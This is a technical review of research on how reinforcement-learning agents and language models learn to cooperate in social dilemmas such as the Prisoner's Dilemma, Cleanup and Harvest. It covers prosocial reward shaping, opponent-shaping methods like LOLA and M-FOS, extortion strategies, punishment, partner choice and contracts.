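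In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, guilt reduces the reward for exploiting a cooperator from 4 to 4 − 4β, so greed disappears once β exceeds one quarter. But cooperating with a defector still earns less than defecting (0 versus 1), so fear remains and the game becomes a Stag Hunt. Envy increases fear by reducing the exploited player's reward from 0 to −4α.

Players in a grid world collect rewards at different times, so Hughes and colleagues compared running totals in which older rewards gradually fade. This lets a small β have a large effect. If each total keeps 95% of its value from one step to the next, an agent that eats one apple while the others eat none is penalized by β, then 0.95β, and so on, for a total of 20β. With β at 0.05, one of the values that worked best, the penalties cancel the apple's reward of 1.

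In Cleanup, groups of five agents with guilt learned to cooperate, with two agents consistently cleaning. Cleaning reduces guilt quickly because it produces apples for the others. Envy did not help. Envious agents can use a beam that takes 1 point from them and 50 from the target, but punishing someone doesn't make cleaning any more attractive.

In Harvest, envy was far more effective than guilt. A single envious agent among five could make the harvest sustainable by fining the others as soon as they took too much, but the fines wiped out much of what the group gained. Guilt produced only a small improvement, because an agent's lead over the others depended heavily on where the apples were.

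Designers set the weights on envy and guilt. Envious agents punish defectors, but Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable" because guilt worked in Cleanup only when a large share of the group had it.

The method also requires agents to see one another's rewards. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) instead has each agent estimate how well its peers are doing by watching what happens to them and applying its own rewards. These estimates recover the benefit of seeing the true rewards in only some cases.

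### Combining altruism and fairness

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined concern for a partner's reward with a preference for equal rewards. Their formula for two agents is

training reward = [a × own^ρ + (1 − a) × partner's^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here "own" and "partner's" are the rewards each agent goes on to collect, a is the weight on the agent's own, and a lower ρ means a stronger preference for equality. When ρ is 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted sum. With a at 0.3, the value used in the main experiments, these are the training rewards for three ways of dividing 6 points:

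| Own, partner's | Weighted sum (ρ = 1) | Preference for equality (ρ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 6, 0 | 1.8 | 0.01 |
| 0, 6 | 4.2 | 1.0 |

If an agent is only altruistic, its best choice is to give everything away. Two such agents have a new coordination problem, since each wants the other to take the apples. The preference for equality makes an even split the best choice.

Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents in Harvest and in a version of Cleanup where the cleaning beam failed half the time. Rewards are the pair's total per step:

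| Training | Cleanup runs in which both cleaned | Cleanup reward | Harvest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 9 of 10 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| Pair's average reward | 0 of 10 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Guilt and envy | 2 of 10 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Own reward only | 0 of 10 | 0.12 | 0.49 |

With a beam that always worked, both agents cleaned in six of ten runs instead of nine.

In Harvest, the three other methods first rose to about the level that the new method eventually reached, then fell well below it. If Wei and colleagues had stopped training early, all four methods would have seemed to produce cooperation. The decline affected even the agents trained on the pair's average reward. These agents had no incentive to exploit each other, so selfishness can't be the only cause. The agents may also have become too good at harvesting, as Perolat and colleagues' agents did.

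The Harvest result is tentative because each method used only one random seed. When Wei and colleagues tried groups of five, even a very strong preference for equality did not fully prevent the decline. The agents also tended not to punish free-riders, so the method offers little protection against defectors.

### Mixed populations

Giving every agent the same preferences can prevent them from dividing up the work. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) gave each agent a target angle representing the ratio of others' average reward to its own. The target is 0° for a selfish agent, 45° for one that wants equal rewards and 90° for one that wants others to get everything. An agent receives a penalty for missing its target.

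They trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches. Equality runs from 0, when one agent gets everything, to 1:

| Population | HarvestPatch reward | Equality | Cleanup reward | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
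| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

In the all-altruist populations, most agents served the group while a few specialised in taking the apples, against their own preferences. The mixed populations averaging 75° shared rewards much more evenly, and in Cleanup they earned more than three times as much.

McKee and colleagues attribute this improvement to diversity, but they did not train a population in which every agent had a target angle of 75°. Uniform and mixed populations can be compared directly only at 45°, where mixing made little difference. The average target angle may therefore explain much of the improvement. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of angles was associated with a higher median reward in HarvestPatch when the average angle was high, but not in Cleanup.

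Varied preferences may also prepare agents for new partners. In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) trained agents to do well against partners with different preferences. This improved the agents' performance with new partners in some situations, but not all.

### Agents that reward one another

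Agents can also learn to set one another's rewards. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, gave each agent an ordinary policy and a separate "incentive function", a neural network that decides how much to reward each co-player for its actions. The agents repeat four steps:

1. They play, and each receives the game's rewards plus any incentives from others.
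2. Each updates its policy to earn more of both.
3. They play again with the new policies.
4. Each adjusts its incentive function according to how the incentives changed the others' learning, and how this affected its own reward from the game. It also counts the cost of giving.

The last step is needed because an incentive benefits the giver only after the recipient has learned from it, often many games later. Agents that treated giving a reward as an ordinary move learned to use it only occasionally.

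Yang and colleagues illustrate the method with a game in which one agent must pull a lever, for a penalty of 1, before the other can leave through a door and receive a reward of 10. Ordinary learners never solved it, but agents with incentive functions learned to reward the lever-puller and came close to the maximum total of 9. In Cleanup, one agent became a cleaner, and the other collected nearly all the apples while rewarding the cleaner. Yang and colleagues also prove that two agents with incentive functions reach mutual cooperation in a simple Prisoner's Dilemma if they know the exact gradients.

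These agents cooperate because each gives the other an incentive to, without a designer choosing how much they should care about each other. But when Yang and colleagues paired one with an ordinary learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it rewarded its partner for cooperating while defecting itself. The researchers leave open how to stop an agent from using incentives to exploit others.

The incentives can also become less accurate over time. Late in Cleanup training, the harvester began rewarding shots that missed the waste. Its partner had been cleaning properly for so long that the harvester no longer had experience of the difference between hits and misses. In the lever game, agents that kept exploring enough continued to reward the right actions.

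Incentives of a fixed size can also stop working when a game's payoffs change. A bonus of 1.5 for cooperating outweighs the one-point gain from defecting in the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, but if all the payoffs double, the gain rises to two points and the bonus is too small. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* addresses incentives that agents give each other in games whose rewards change.

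### Rewards inferred from group outcomes

Designers may find it easier to recognise a good outcome than to write a reward that leads to it. In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) recorded 500 games in which two agents moved at random around an apple tree and some of the apples disappeared halfway through. They ranked the games by how well the group coped, based on consumption, remaining apples, equality and the time between meals. They then used an algorithm to find a reward function that gave higher totals to the better-ranked games, and added it to each agent's ordinary reward for eating apples.

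In tests with new disruptions, agents trained this way ate the last apple in 13.2% of games. In a larger version with four agents, they did so in 6 of 50 games, while agents trained only to eat apples did so in 25 of 50. In that version, the agents trained this way also ate more apples in total, but their score for coping with disruption, which the method was meant to raise, was not significantly higher.

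The designers still determined much of the result. They chose what counted as a good outcome, and the best reward function used six features they had selected by hand, such as each agent's distance from the nearest apple. One disruption made an agent move randomly for 150 steps, which tests whether the group can withstand a malfunction but not a deliberate defector.

### Moral rewards for language models

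In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1. They used rewards based on moral theories. A utilitarian reward counted both players' payoffs, and a duty-based reward penalised the model for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated.

The utilitarian model learned to cooperate whatever its partner did, which makes it easy to exploit. The earlier calculation predicts this behavior for an agent that counts both payoffs equally. The duty-based rule doesn't require cooperation with a defector, but it gives no reason to retaliate either. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) also notes that moral training can encourage cooperation while making models easier for selfish agents to exploit.

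Some of the strategies carried over to four other matrix games. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that these games are too similar to the training game to prove that the model had learned a general moral principle. A model that had only learned to prefer the cooperative-looking move could also do well in several of them.

Training on examples can produce a model that cooperates more selectively. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to follow moral preferences and tested it in Prisoner's Dilemmas where the second player sees the first player's move. In three of four such games, the model always cooperated when it moved first and always copied the first player's move when it moved second. In the fourth, it returned cooperation only 32% of the time. However, two cooperators in that game earned less in total than a defector and a cooperator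 (90 versus 100), so the game did not meet this report's definition of a social dilemma.

This behaviour comes close to what *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* calls robustness to exploitation, where an agent stops cooperating once it has evidence that its partner won't cooperate.

### When the added reward is removed

Hughes, McKee, Yang and their colleagues kept the new rewards or incentives in place throughout training, so their results don't show whether cooperation would continue once these were removed. The harder test is to restore the selfish reward and let the agents keep learning, since agents that have stopped learning will keep the same policy whatever the reward.

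Judging from the payoffs, whether cooperation lasts seems to depend on the game. In the Stag Hunt, joint hunting is stable under the original payoffs, so cooperation can outlast a temporary prosocial reward. For example, Yasir and colleagues temporarily changed their agents' rewards, and the agents hunted part of the time afterward.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either of two agents that have learned to cooperate unconditionally can gain a point by defecting once the prosocial reward ends, and neither has learned to retaliate. Selfish training can also undo cooperation that a model acquired in some other way, as it did for the initially cooperative language models in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. Conversely, Tennant and colleagues found that moral rewards partly reversed a selfish strategy that a model had learned earlier.

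A temporary reward is therefore most likely to have a lasting effect if it leads agents to an equilibrium of the original game. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, it would have to teach them reciprocity.

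## Can agents learn to cooperate by influencing how others learn?

A reciprocal agent can teach a selfish co-player to cooperate by making cooperation the more rewarding choice. Designers can build such an agent by hand, or they can let agents discover reciprocity by training them to account for how their co-players learn. Both approaches have worked in small games, but agents trained the second way also learn to exploit less sophisticated partners.

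### Reciprocity built by hand

Tit-for-tat only has to copy a move, but in games such as Coins and Pong no single move counts as cooperating. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore built an agent that judges its partner by results. They trained a cooperative policy on the sum of both players' rewards and a "safe" policy on each player's own reward. The finished agent starts with the cooperative policy and switches between the two as follows:

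1. When the partner departs from the cooperative policy, the agent simulates the rest of the game many times, both from the partner's actual move and from the cooperative one. The difference in the partner's average reward is what it gained by deviating.
2. The agent adds up these gains and keeps cooperating while the total is below a threshold.
3. Above the threshold, it plays the safe policy for long enough to cost the partner more than it gained, then goes back to cooperating.

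Suppose the partner has gained 2 points, and the designers want the punishment to take away more than 1.5 times that gain. If the partner loses half a point on each step of the safe policy, the punishment has to last seven steps.

Lerer and Peysakhovich compared four agents in Coins, averaging 1,000 games for each pairing:

| Agent | Score with a copy of itself | Score against a defector, compared with a defector's own | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
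|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always selfish | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Switching agent | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |

The switching agent was the only one whose partner did better by cooperating. The grim-trigger agent switched permanently to the safe policy as soon as its partner made any move its own cooperative policy would not have made. It mistook harmless differences for defection and ended up acting selfishly even with a copy of itself.

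Next, they fixed one player's policy in Coins and trained a new selfish agent against it. The new agent learned to exploit a partner that always cooperated and to grab coins from a selfish one. With the switching agent, it learned to cooperate, which earned both more. However, the designers had built reciprocity into the switching agent, and training that agent required its partner's rewards as well as its own. The method also assumes that any cooperative policy works with any other, which is not true in games with competing conventions.

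### Anticipating a co-player's next step

Learning-aware agents are meant to find reciprocity themselves. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method, LOLA. A LOLA agent assumes that its co-player is an independent learner (a "naive learner") about to take one learning step, and it tries to maximise its own return after that step.

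Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two agents' policy parameters, and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns. The LOLA agent changes θ₁ by

δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

Here ∇₁ and ∇₂ are gradients with respect to θ₁ and θ₂, δ is the agent's own step size, and η is the step size it expects its co-player to use. A naive learner uses only the first term.

The donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 shows why the second term favours reciprocity. To keep the example simple, suppose that the co-player learns only how often to cooperate, and the LOLA agent learns only its degree of reciprocity, r₁. If r₁ starts at 0 and the co-player cooperates half the time, the parts of the update are:

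- **∇₁V₁ = −0.5.** Each act of cooperation costs the agent 1 point, and becoming more reciprocal means cooperating more often with a co-player that cooperates half the time. A naive learner would therefore lower r₁.
- **∇₂V₁ = 3.** The agent gains 3 points each time the co-player cooperates.
- **∇₁∇₂V₂ = 3.** Each act of cooperation changes the co-player's payoff by 3r₁ − 1, so raising r₁ strengthens its incentive to cooperate.

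Without the common factor δ, the update is −0.5 + 9η, so the agent becomes more reciprocal if it expects the co-player's step size η to exceed 1/18.

Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of agents 50 times in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that gave each player −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. With exact gradients, LOLA pairs averaged −1.06 and naive pairs −1.98. The researchers classed 81% of LOLA outcomes and 20.8% of naive outcomes as tit-for-tat, but naive pairs scored barely more than constant defectors, so the rewards are the clearer measure. When the agents estimated gradients from sampled games, LOLA pairs averaged −1.17.

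### When both agents use LOLA

LOLA requires an agent to know its co-player's parameters, payoffs and learning rule. In Coins, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour when the agents could see each other's parameters, and about 60% when they had to infer the parameters from behaviour. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour.

LOLA's assumptions are also inconsistent when two LOLA agents meet, because each treats the other as a naive learner. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) attributes LOLA's failures to agents pressing ahead because they expect their opponent to respond. This can lead to heavy losses in a game of Chicken. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) used a version in which both players lose 100 points if neither swerves and get 0 if both do. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged about −86.

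An agent could instead assume that its co-player also uses LOLA, and that the co-player assumes the same in return, but these calculations do not always converge. In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to produce a pair of learning rules that correctly anticipate each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents using these rules earned close to the maximum joint payoff but did not learn tit-for-tat, so correctly anticipating a partner's learning is not enough to produce reciprocity. The paper also proves that rules that correctly anticipate each other can still push agents away from stable outcomes of the game.

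### Advantage alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, derived a simpler method. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's average in that situation. Ordinary policy-gradient learning makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage alignment replaces the agent's own advantage with

own advantage now + βγ × (discounted sum of own past advantages) × co-player's advantage now

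where γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the effect. Suppose helping a partner has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and 1.5 for the partner, and βγ is 0.5. If the agent's past advantages add up to 2, the adjusted advantage is +1, and the agent becomes more likely to help. If they add up to −2, the adjusted advantage is −2, and it becomes less likely to help. The formula thus builds in reciprocity by rewarding the agent for helping partners when the interaction has gone well.

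The derivation assumes that co-players pursue their own returns and favour actions they expect to bring more. Duque and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, LOLA's correction has a similar form. They also prove that their extra term vanishes at any Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, so the method doesn't push agents out of it once they are there.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned something close to tit-for-tat across ten random seeds. In a seven-player version of Harvest, five copies of an agent gathered apples alongside two exploitative bots. Advantage alignment scored 1.63 on Melting Pot's normalised scale, and the best alternative scored 0.94. The 1.63 came from the best of ten trained agents, so it does not show how reliably the method works. For larger groups, *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026)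 gives a formula that sums the extra term over all co-players.

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche and colleagues chose advantage alignment for training language models because it had performed well in complex games and was practical to run at scale. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) later left it out of a tournament in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* because it failed their checks against its published results.

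### Learning to shape others over many games

LOLA looks one step ahead. Lu and colleagues' method, M-FOS, treats a long series of games as a single larger game. The co-player learns after each game, and M-FOS maximises its total reward over the series. It therefore needs no model of how the co-player learns, because it can find out by trial and error. Lu and colleagues used the same Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs as Foerster and colleagues:

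| Agent and partner | Agent's average | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS and naive | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

M-FOS agents cooperated with each other but left naive learners worse off than mutual defection would have. The result against LOLA depended on how Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS. The table shows the result for the version trained with a genetic algorithm, while a version trained by policy gradient cooperated with LOLA. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) presents Shaper, a simplified form of M-FOS for larger games.

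Against a partner that always made the best reply, M-FOS learned a strategy close to extortion. The physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson described such strategies in 2012. An extortioner rewards cooperation just enough to make it the partner's best choice, while keeping the larger share of the gains. With payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, one example cooperates with these probabilities:

| Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the extortioner defected | Both defected |
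|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |

Against an extortioner, a partner that always defects ends up with 1 point a round, while one that always cooperates averages 2.14 and leaves the extortioner averaging 3.29. The extortioner's degree of reciprocity is one half, above this game's threshold of one third, so a selfish learner gains by cooperating with it.

### How extortion can turn into cooperation

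Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, found that extortion can be a step towards cooperation. They ran three experiments on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma:

1. They trained a learning-aware agent against naive learners, and it learned to extort them. It did so even if it started as always-defect, because it could observe how its behaviour in one game changed its partner's play in later ones.
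2. They then trained two extortioners against each other, and both became cooperative.
3. They trained learning-aware agents in a group that also contained naive learners, and the learning-aware agents learned to cooperate. Without the naive learners, they remained stuck in mutual defection.

The example strategy above helps explain the second result. Two such extortioners eventually both defect and never cooperate again, so each earns 1 point a round. Either could raise its average to 2.14 by always cooperating. Each one's strategy therefore gives the other an incentive to cooperate more.

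Learning-aware agents need naive learners in their group to discover that their behaviour can change a partner. If every agent is learning-aware, nobody's policy changes during the series of games over which an agent counts its rewards, so an agent gets no evidence that reciprocity would teach the others to cooperate. When naive learners were included, always defecting was no longer an equilibrium. Lu and colleagues had trained M-FOS in a similar way, starting against naive learners and gradually replacing them with other M-FOS agents.

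LOLA combines the same two pressures if it looks only a few steps ahead. Each LOLA agent simulates a naive learner that starts from its co-player's current policy. After a few simulated steps, that learner still resembles the real co-player, which resists extortion. After many steps, it can be extorted like any other naive learner. When Meulemans and colleagues increased the number of steps, two LOLA agents tried to extort each other and earned little.

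Meulemans and colleagues also trained neural-network agents in a two-player version of Cleanup, in which players could freeze each other with a beam. Their learning-aware agents got naive partners to do more of the cleaning. When paired with each other, they shared the cleaning more evenly and used the beam less often than agents trained by earlier methods.

### Cooperation from varied partners

Meulemans and colleagues' method still separates agents that learn quickly from agents that observe them and learn slowly. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) showed that one agent can play both roles. Its agents were recurrent neural networks that remembered the whole game so far. Such a network can learn "in context", adapting to its partner during a game without changing its weights. Ordinary training changes the weights more slowly,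 over many games.

Each game was a Prisoner's Dilemma of 100 rounds. Every agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. Weis and colleagues defined each fixed strategy by five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents weren't told which kind of partner they had, so they had to infer it from the partner's moves.

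Weis and colleagues trained agents with either A2C, a standard policy-gradient method, or predictive policy improvement. In the second method, a network learned to predict the course of a game, and the agent used these predictions to simulate 15 rounds ahead and favour the moves that turned out best. Across ten random seeds, agents trained by either method learned to cooperate with each other. During training, they mostly defected against fixed strategies that did not behave like tit-for-tat, so those strategies hadn't simply taught them to cooperate with everyone.

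Agents trained by both methods fell into mutual defection when Weis and colleagues made either of two changes:

- **They removed the fixed strategies.** The agents then had no varied partners to adapt to.
- **They identified the co-player at the start of each game.** An agent was told a fixed strategy's exact probabilities, or that its partner was another learner. It no longer had to work out how to respond during the game.

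The second change is more informative because the agents still met the same variety of partners. Variety seems to help only if the agents have to adapt to it. The first comparison is harder to interpret for predictive policy improvement because Weis and colleagues also changed its initial training data from games between random strategies to random moves.

They then tested the proposed mechanism one step at a time:

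1. An agent trained only against random fixed strategies learned to identify each one during a game and move towards the best reply.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, because an agent that adapts to its partner can be induced to cooperate on unfair terms.
3. They trained two of these extortioners against each other, and both moved towards cooperation, first within individual games and then in their lasting policies.

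The third step was less reliable with A2C. The A2C extortioners also began to cooperate, but with some of the five random seeds they later returned to mutual defection.

Once the choice of partners made adaptation worthwhile, these agents learned to cooperate through ordinary selfish training, without an altered reward or a built-in model of how others learn. This is strong evidence that selfish reward alone does not explain mutual defection. But every game had exactly 100 rounds. Weis and colleagues say that their small networks behaved as though the game had no end, but more capable agents might learn to defect in the last round, and cooperation could then break down in earlier rounds too.

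### Larger groups and weaker partners

Weis and colleagues tested only the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, and results from other learning-aware methods suggest that larger groups will be harder. In *Leading the Pack*, Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023) put Shaper agents into games with three to five players. A single Shaper's advantage over naive learning shrank as the number of players grew. The Shaper had the most trouble in a Stag Hunt and a shared-resource game, where several players had to cooperate before anyone benefited.

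Adding more Shapers didn't always help. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, groups did best when about a third of the players were Shapers. When most players were Shapers, total reward fell because the Shapers exploited the few remaining naive learners too heavily.

Methods that work in matrix games can also fail in games that require longer sequences of actions. Lee and colleagues used trial and error to discover DUOS, a learning rule that needs only the agent's own experience and payoffs. It won their Prisoner's Dilemma tournament, but in Coins it behaved almost exactly like an ordinary policy-gradient learner. They have not yet tried it in Harvest or Cleanup. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) extends this research to language models, pairing a naive learner with a model that updates only after observing several of its partner's updates.

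DUOS also shows that a learning-aware agent may treat weaker partners differently from copies of itself. After 50 matches of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%. When DUOS used its final policy throughout, the naive learner cooperated only 14.1% of the time, so DUOS had obtained the earlier cooperation by changing its behaviour as its partner learned. Copies of DUOS cooperated with each other in 99.8% of the final rounds. But when copies met in training, Lee and colleagues credited each with the average of both players' payoffs. This removed their conflict of interest, so their cooperation is weaker evidence than that of Weis and colleagues' agents.

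Extortion does not always harm the weaker partner. In two-player Cleanup, naive learners earned more with Meulemans and colleagues' agents than with agents trained by earlier methods, even though the learners did more of the cleaning. In Coins, however, M-FOS averaged 44 points while its naive partner lost 25.

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) sets three goals for an agent that learns only from its own reward. The agent should keep cooperating with partners that do the same, avoid being exploited, and bring would-be defectors round to cooperating. An agent could meet all three goals by cooperating with its equals and extorting everyone else.

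## Can punishment, partner choice and binding agreements make cooperation learnable?

Designers can change the rules of interaction without changing agents' selfish goals or learning methods. They can let agents fine one another, choose their partners or sign agreements they can't break. Selfish agents have learned to use partner choice, contracts and mediators well. The evidence for punishment is weaker, because in the most successful experiment a formula determined when agents would punish.

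### Punishment and the second-order problem

Punishment takes away the gain from defecting. Suppose five players each decide whether to put 1 point into a pot, which the experimenters triple and share equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own point and so loses 0.4. If each of the other four players fines a defector 0.2, the defector loses 0.8, which is more than the 0.4 it would lose by contributing, so contributing becomes the better choice.

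But punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, while everyone benefits from the extra contributions. Three fines of 0.2 still outweigh the 0.4 that a defector saves, so any one of the four punishers can stop and leave the punishing to the others. If they all do this, nobody punishes and defection returns. This is the second-order free-rider problem. One remedy is to punish those who fail to punish, but Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) point out in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* that this can go on forever, since somebody must then punish those who don't punish the non-punishers.

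Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, tried to make punishment cheaper by avoiding fines that do no good. Their method has three parts:

1. Each agent trains a neural network to predict which of a co-player's possible moves would most reduce the agent's own reward. Moves that get more than an equal share of the predicted probability count as defections.
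2. The agent fines a co-player that defects, and the fine is larger for more harmful moves.
3. The agent checks at regular intervals whether the co-player's defections have fallen. The more often they haven't, the less often it punishes.

In the five-player game above, any fine over 0.1 from each of the others should be enough. In the simulations, a fine of 0.2 produced full cooperation only when punishing cost the punisher 0.4 or less, while fines of 0.3 or more did so at every cost tested, up to 1.4.

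Tang and colleagues also tested the method in four grid-world games, including Coins and a Stag Hunt. In the Snowdrift game, clearing a pile of snow gives everybody 6 points but costs the agent that clears it 4. In Foraging, some of the 12 agents can pick forbidden berries, which permanently lowers the value of the other agents' berries. The table gives the group's total reward, leaving out fines and the cost of punishing:

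| Version of the method | Coins | Snowdrift | Stag Hunt | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 24.6 | 119.6 | 19.0 | 439.3 |
| With an untrained prediction network | 0.0 | 31.8 | 0.0 | 60.6 |
| Punishing every defection | 24.6 | 119.5 | 19.0 | 438.8 |

Punishing the right moves was essential. Punishing less often when it didn't work made almost no difference among agents that trained together, because they soon stopped defecting. But it kept an agent from endlessly giving up reward to fine a co-player that always defected.

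The agents learned to play in an environment where defectors were fined, but never chose whether to punish. The method therefore avoids the second-order problem instead of solving it, much as the programmed sanctions in Diplomacy do. When Tang and colleagues gave other learning methods an optional punishing action, most failed to use it effectively.

Other researchers have tried to have agents learn from the group's sanctions which behaviour to punish. Tang and colleagues tested one such method, CNM, which bases punishment on group consensus and gives agents an extra reward for punishing. In Coins, both agents ended up punishing every move and never learned to collect coins, so agents can evidently agree on a norm that benefits no one. Dasgupta and Musolesi criticise a study of how agents divide up work because it forced agents to punish according to a central list, so they could neither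 avoid punishing nor punish a cooperator.

Dasgupta and Musolesi ran experiments comparing direct punishment, where an agent punishes its own partner, with third-party punishment, where it punishes another agent for mistreating a third. Third-party punishment led to more cooperation than direct punishment, and combining the two led to the most cooperation in the least time. But populations that used direct punishment earned significantly more reward. Every punishment reduces the reward of both the punisher and the punished, so the most cooperative population doesn't necessarily earn the most reward.

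Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that agents might willingly give up reward to punish defectors if this earned them a good reputation and therefore better partners. But competition for partners could also lead agents to punish cooperators to make their rivals look worse.

### Choosing partners

Under random matching, a defector gets as many games as a cooperator. Partner choice changes this by letting agents seek out cooperators. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) tested it with 20 Q-learners and Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1. In each round, every agent saw what all the others had done in their last game and picked one to play with. The chosen agent could not refuse. Each agent had one neural network for choosing partners and another for playing, and trained both only on its own payoffs.

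With random matching, the agents quickly learned to defect and never recovered. With partner choice, they went through four phases:

1. **Defection.** At first the agents chose partners badly, so a cooperative record brought no benefit and almost all of them defected.
2. **Exploitation.** After about 2,500 episodes, they had learned to pick partners that had just cooperated, and then defected against them. Cooperators at least got more games this way.
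3. **Retaliation.** From about 5,000 episodes, the chosen agents learned to defect against partners that had just defected. Exploitation became less profitable, and by 10,000 episodes mutual cooperation was the most common outcome. About 90% of chosen partners had cooperated in their previous game.
4. **Stable cooperation.** After about 15,000 episodes, most games ended in mutual cooperation and most agents played tit-for-tat.

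Exploitation helped lead to cooperation, as it did with the extortioners that later cooperated with each other. It first gave agents a reason to tell cooperators from defectors, and then gave the cooperators a reason to retaliate.

The second-order problem reappeared because a tit-for-tat agent that punished a defector had a defection on its own record, which made others less likely to choose it next time. During the third phase, unconditional cooperators kept clean records and earned more than the agents that were protecting them.

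The result also depended on how much the agents explored. When they explored more, they went through the phases faster but cooperated less at the end. When they explored too little, they never reached cooperation, even with twice as many episodes.

### Reputation and information about partners

A reputation system lets strangers see an agent's past behaviour, so a defector can lose out even if it never meets the same victim again. But agents don't always learn to cooperate under such a system. Dasgupta and Musolesi describe an earlier study in which Q-learners settled on poor outcomes despite a central reputation system that should, in theory, have supported cooperation.

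More information can even reduce cooperation. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) repeated the partner-choice experiment with 32 agents, varying how many of a partner's past moves an agent could see and whether it could see the partner's identity. When agents couldn't see identities, they reached similar levels of cooperation whether they saw 1, 5 or 10 past moves. When they could see identities, both partners cooperated in less than 30% of games if agents saw only one past move, and in more than 50% if they saw 5 or 10.

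Son and colleagues explain that when agents can identify one another, exploitation becomes easier to learn than self-defence. A defector only has to learn to exploit one victim, which it can then choose repeatedly, whereas a popular cooperator has to learn separately how to respond to each of the many agents that choose it. A longer record of moves encourages agents to respond to behaviour instead of identity. But it also slowed the spread of cooperation, because defectors could use the record to tell unconditional cooperators from agents that would retaliate.

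Son and colleagues also studied agents that could not choose their partners and were randomly matched with their neighbours on a network. Defection was more common when agents had more neighbours. An agent with many neighbours seldom meets the same one twice in a row, so it has less to gain from building a cooperative relationship. Defection was also more common when fewer steps separated the average pair of agents, even if the number of connections stayed the same. In one type of network, mutual defection stayed below 60% of games when the average distance was above 3.5 steps, but could exceed 90% when it was below 3. Son and colleagues suggest that defection spreads faster through networks with short distances.

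### Contracts

In a contract, agents agree in advance that one will pay another if a certain condition is met. Suppose two players in the usual Prisoner's Dilemma agree that anyone who defects must pay the other 1.5 points. If both defect, the payments cancel out. A player's rewards are then:

| Player's move | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 |
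| Defect | 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 | 1 |

Cooperating is now the better reply to either move, as it would be with any payment above 1 point. Each player also has a reason to sign, since they can expect 3 points with the contract and 1 without it. If both cooperate, neither has to pay.

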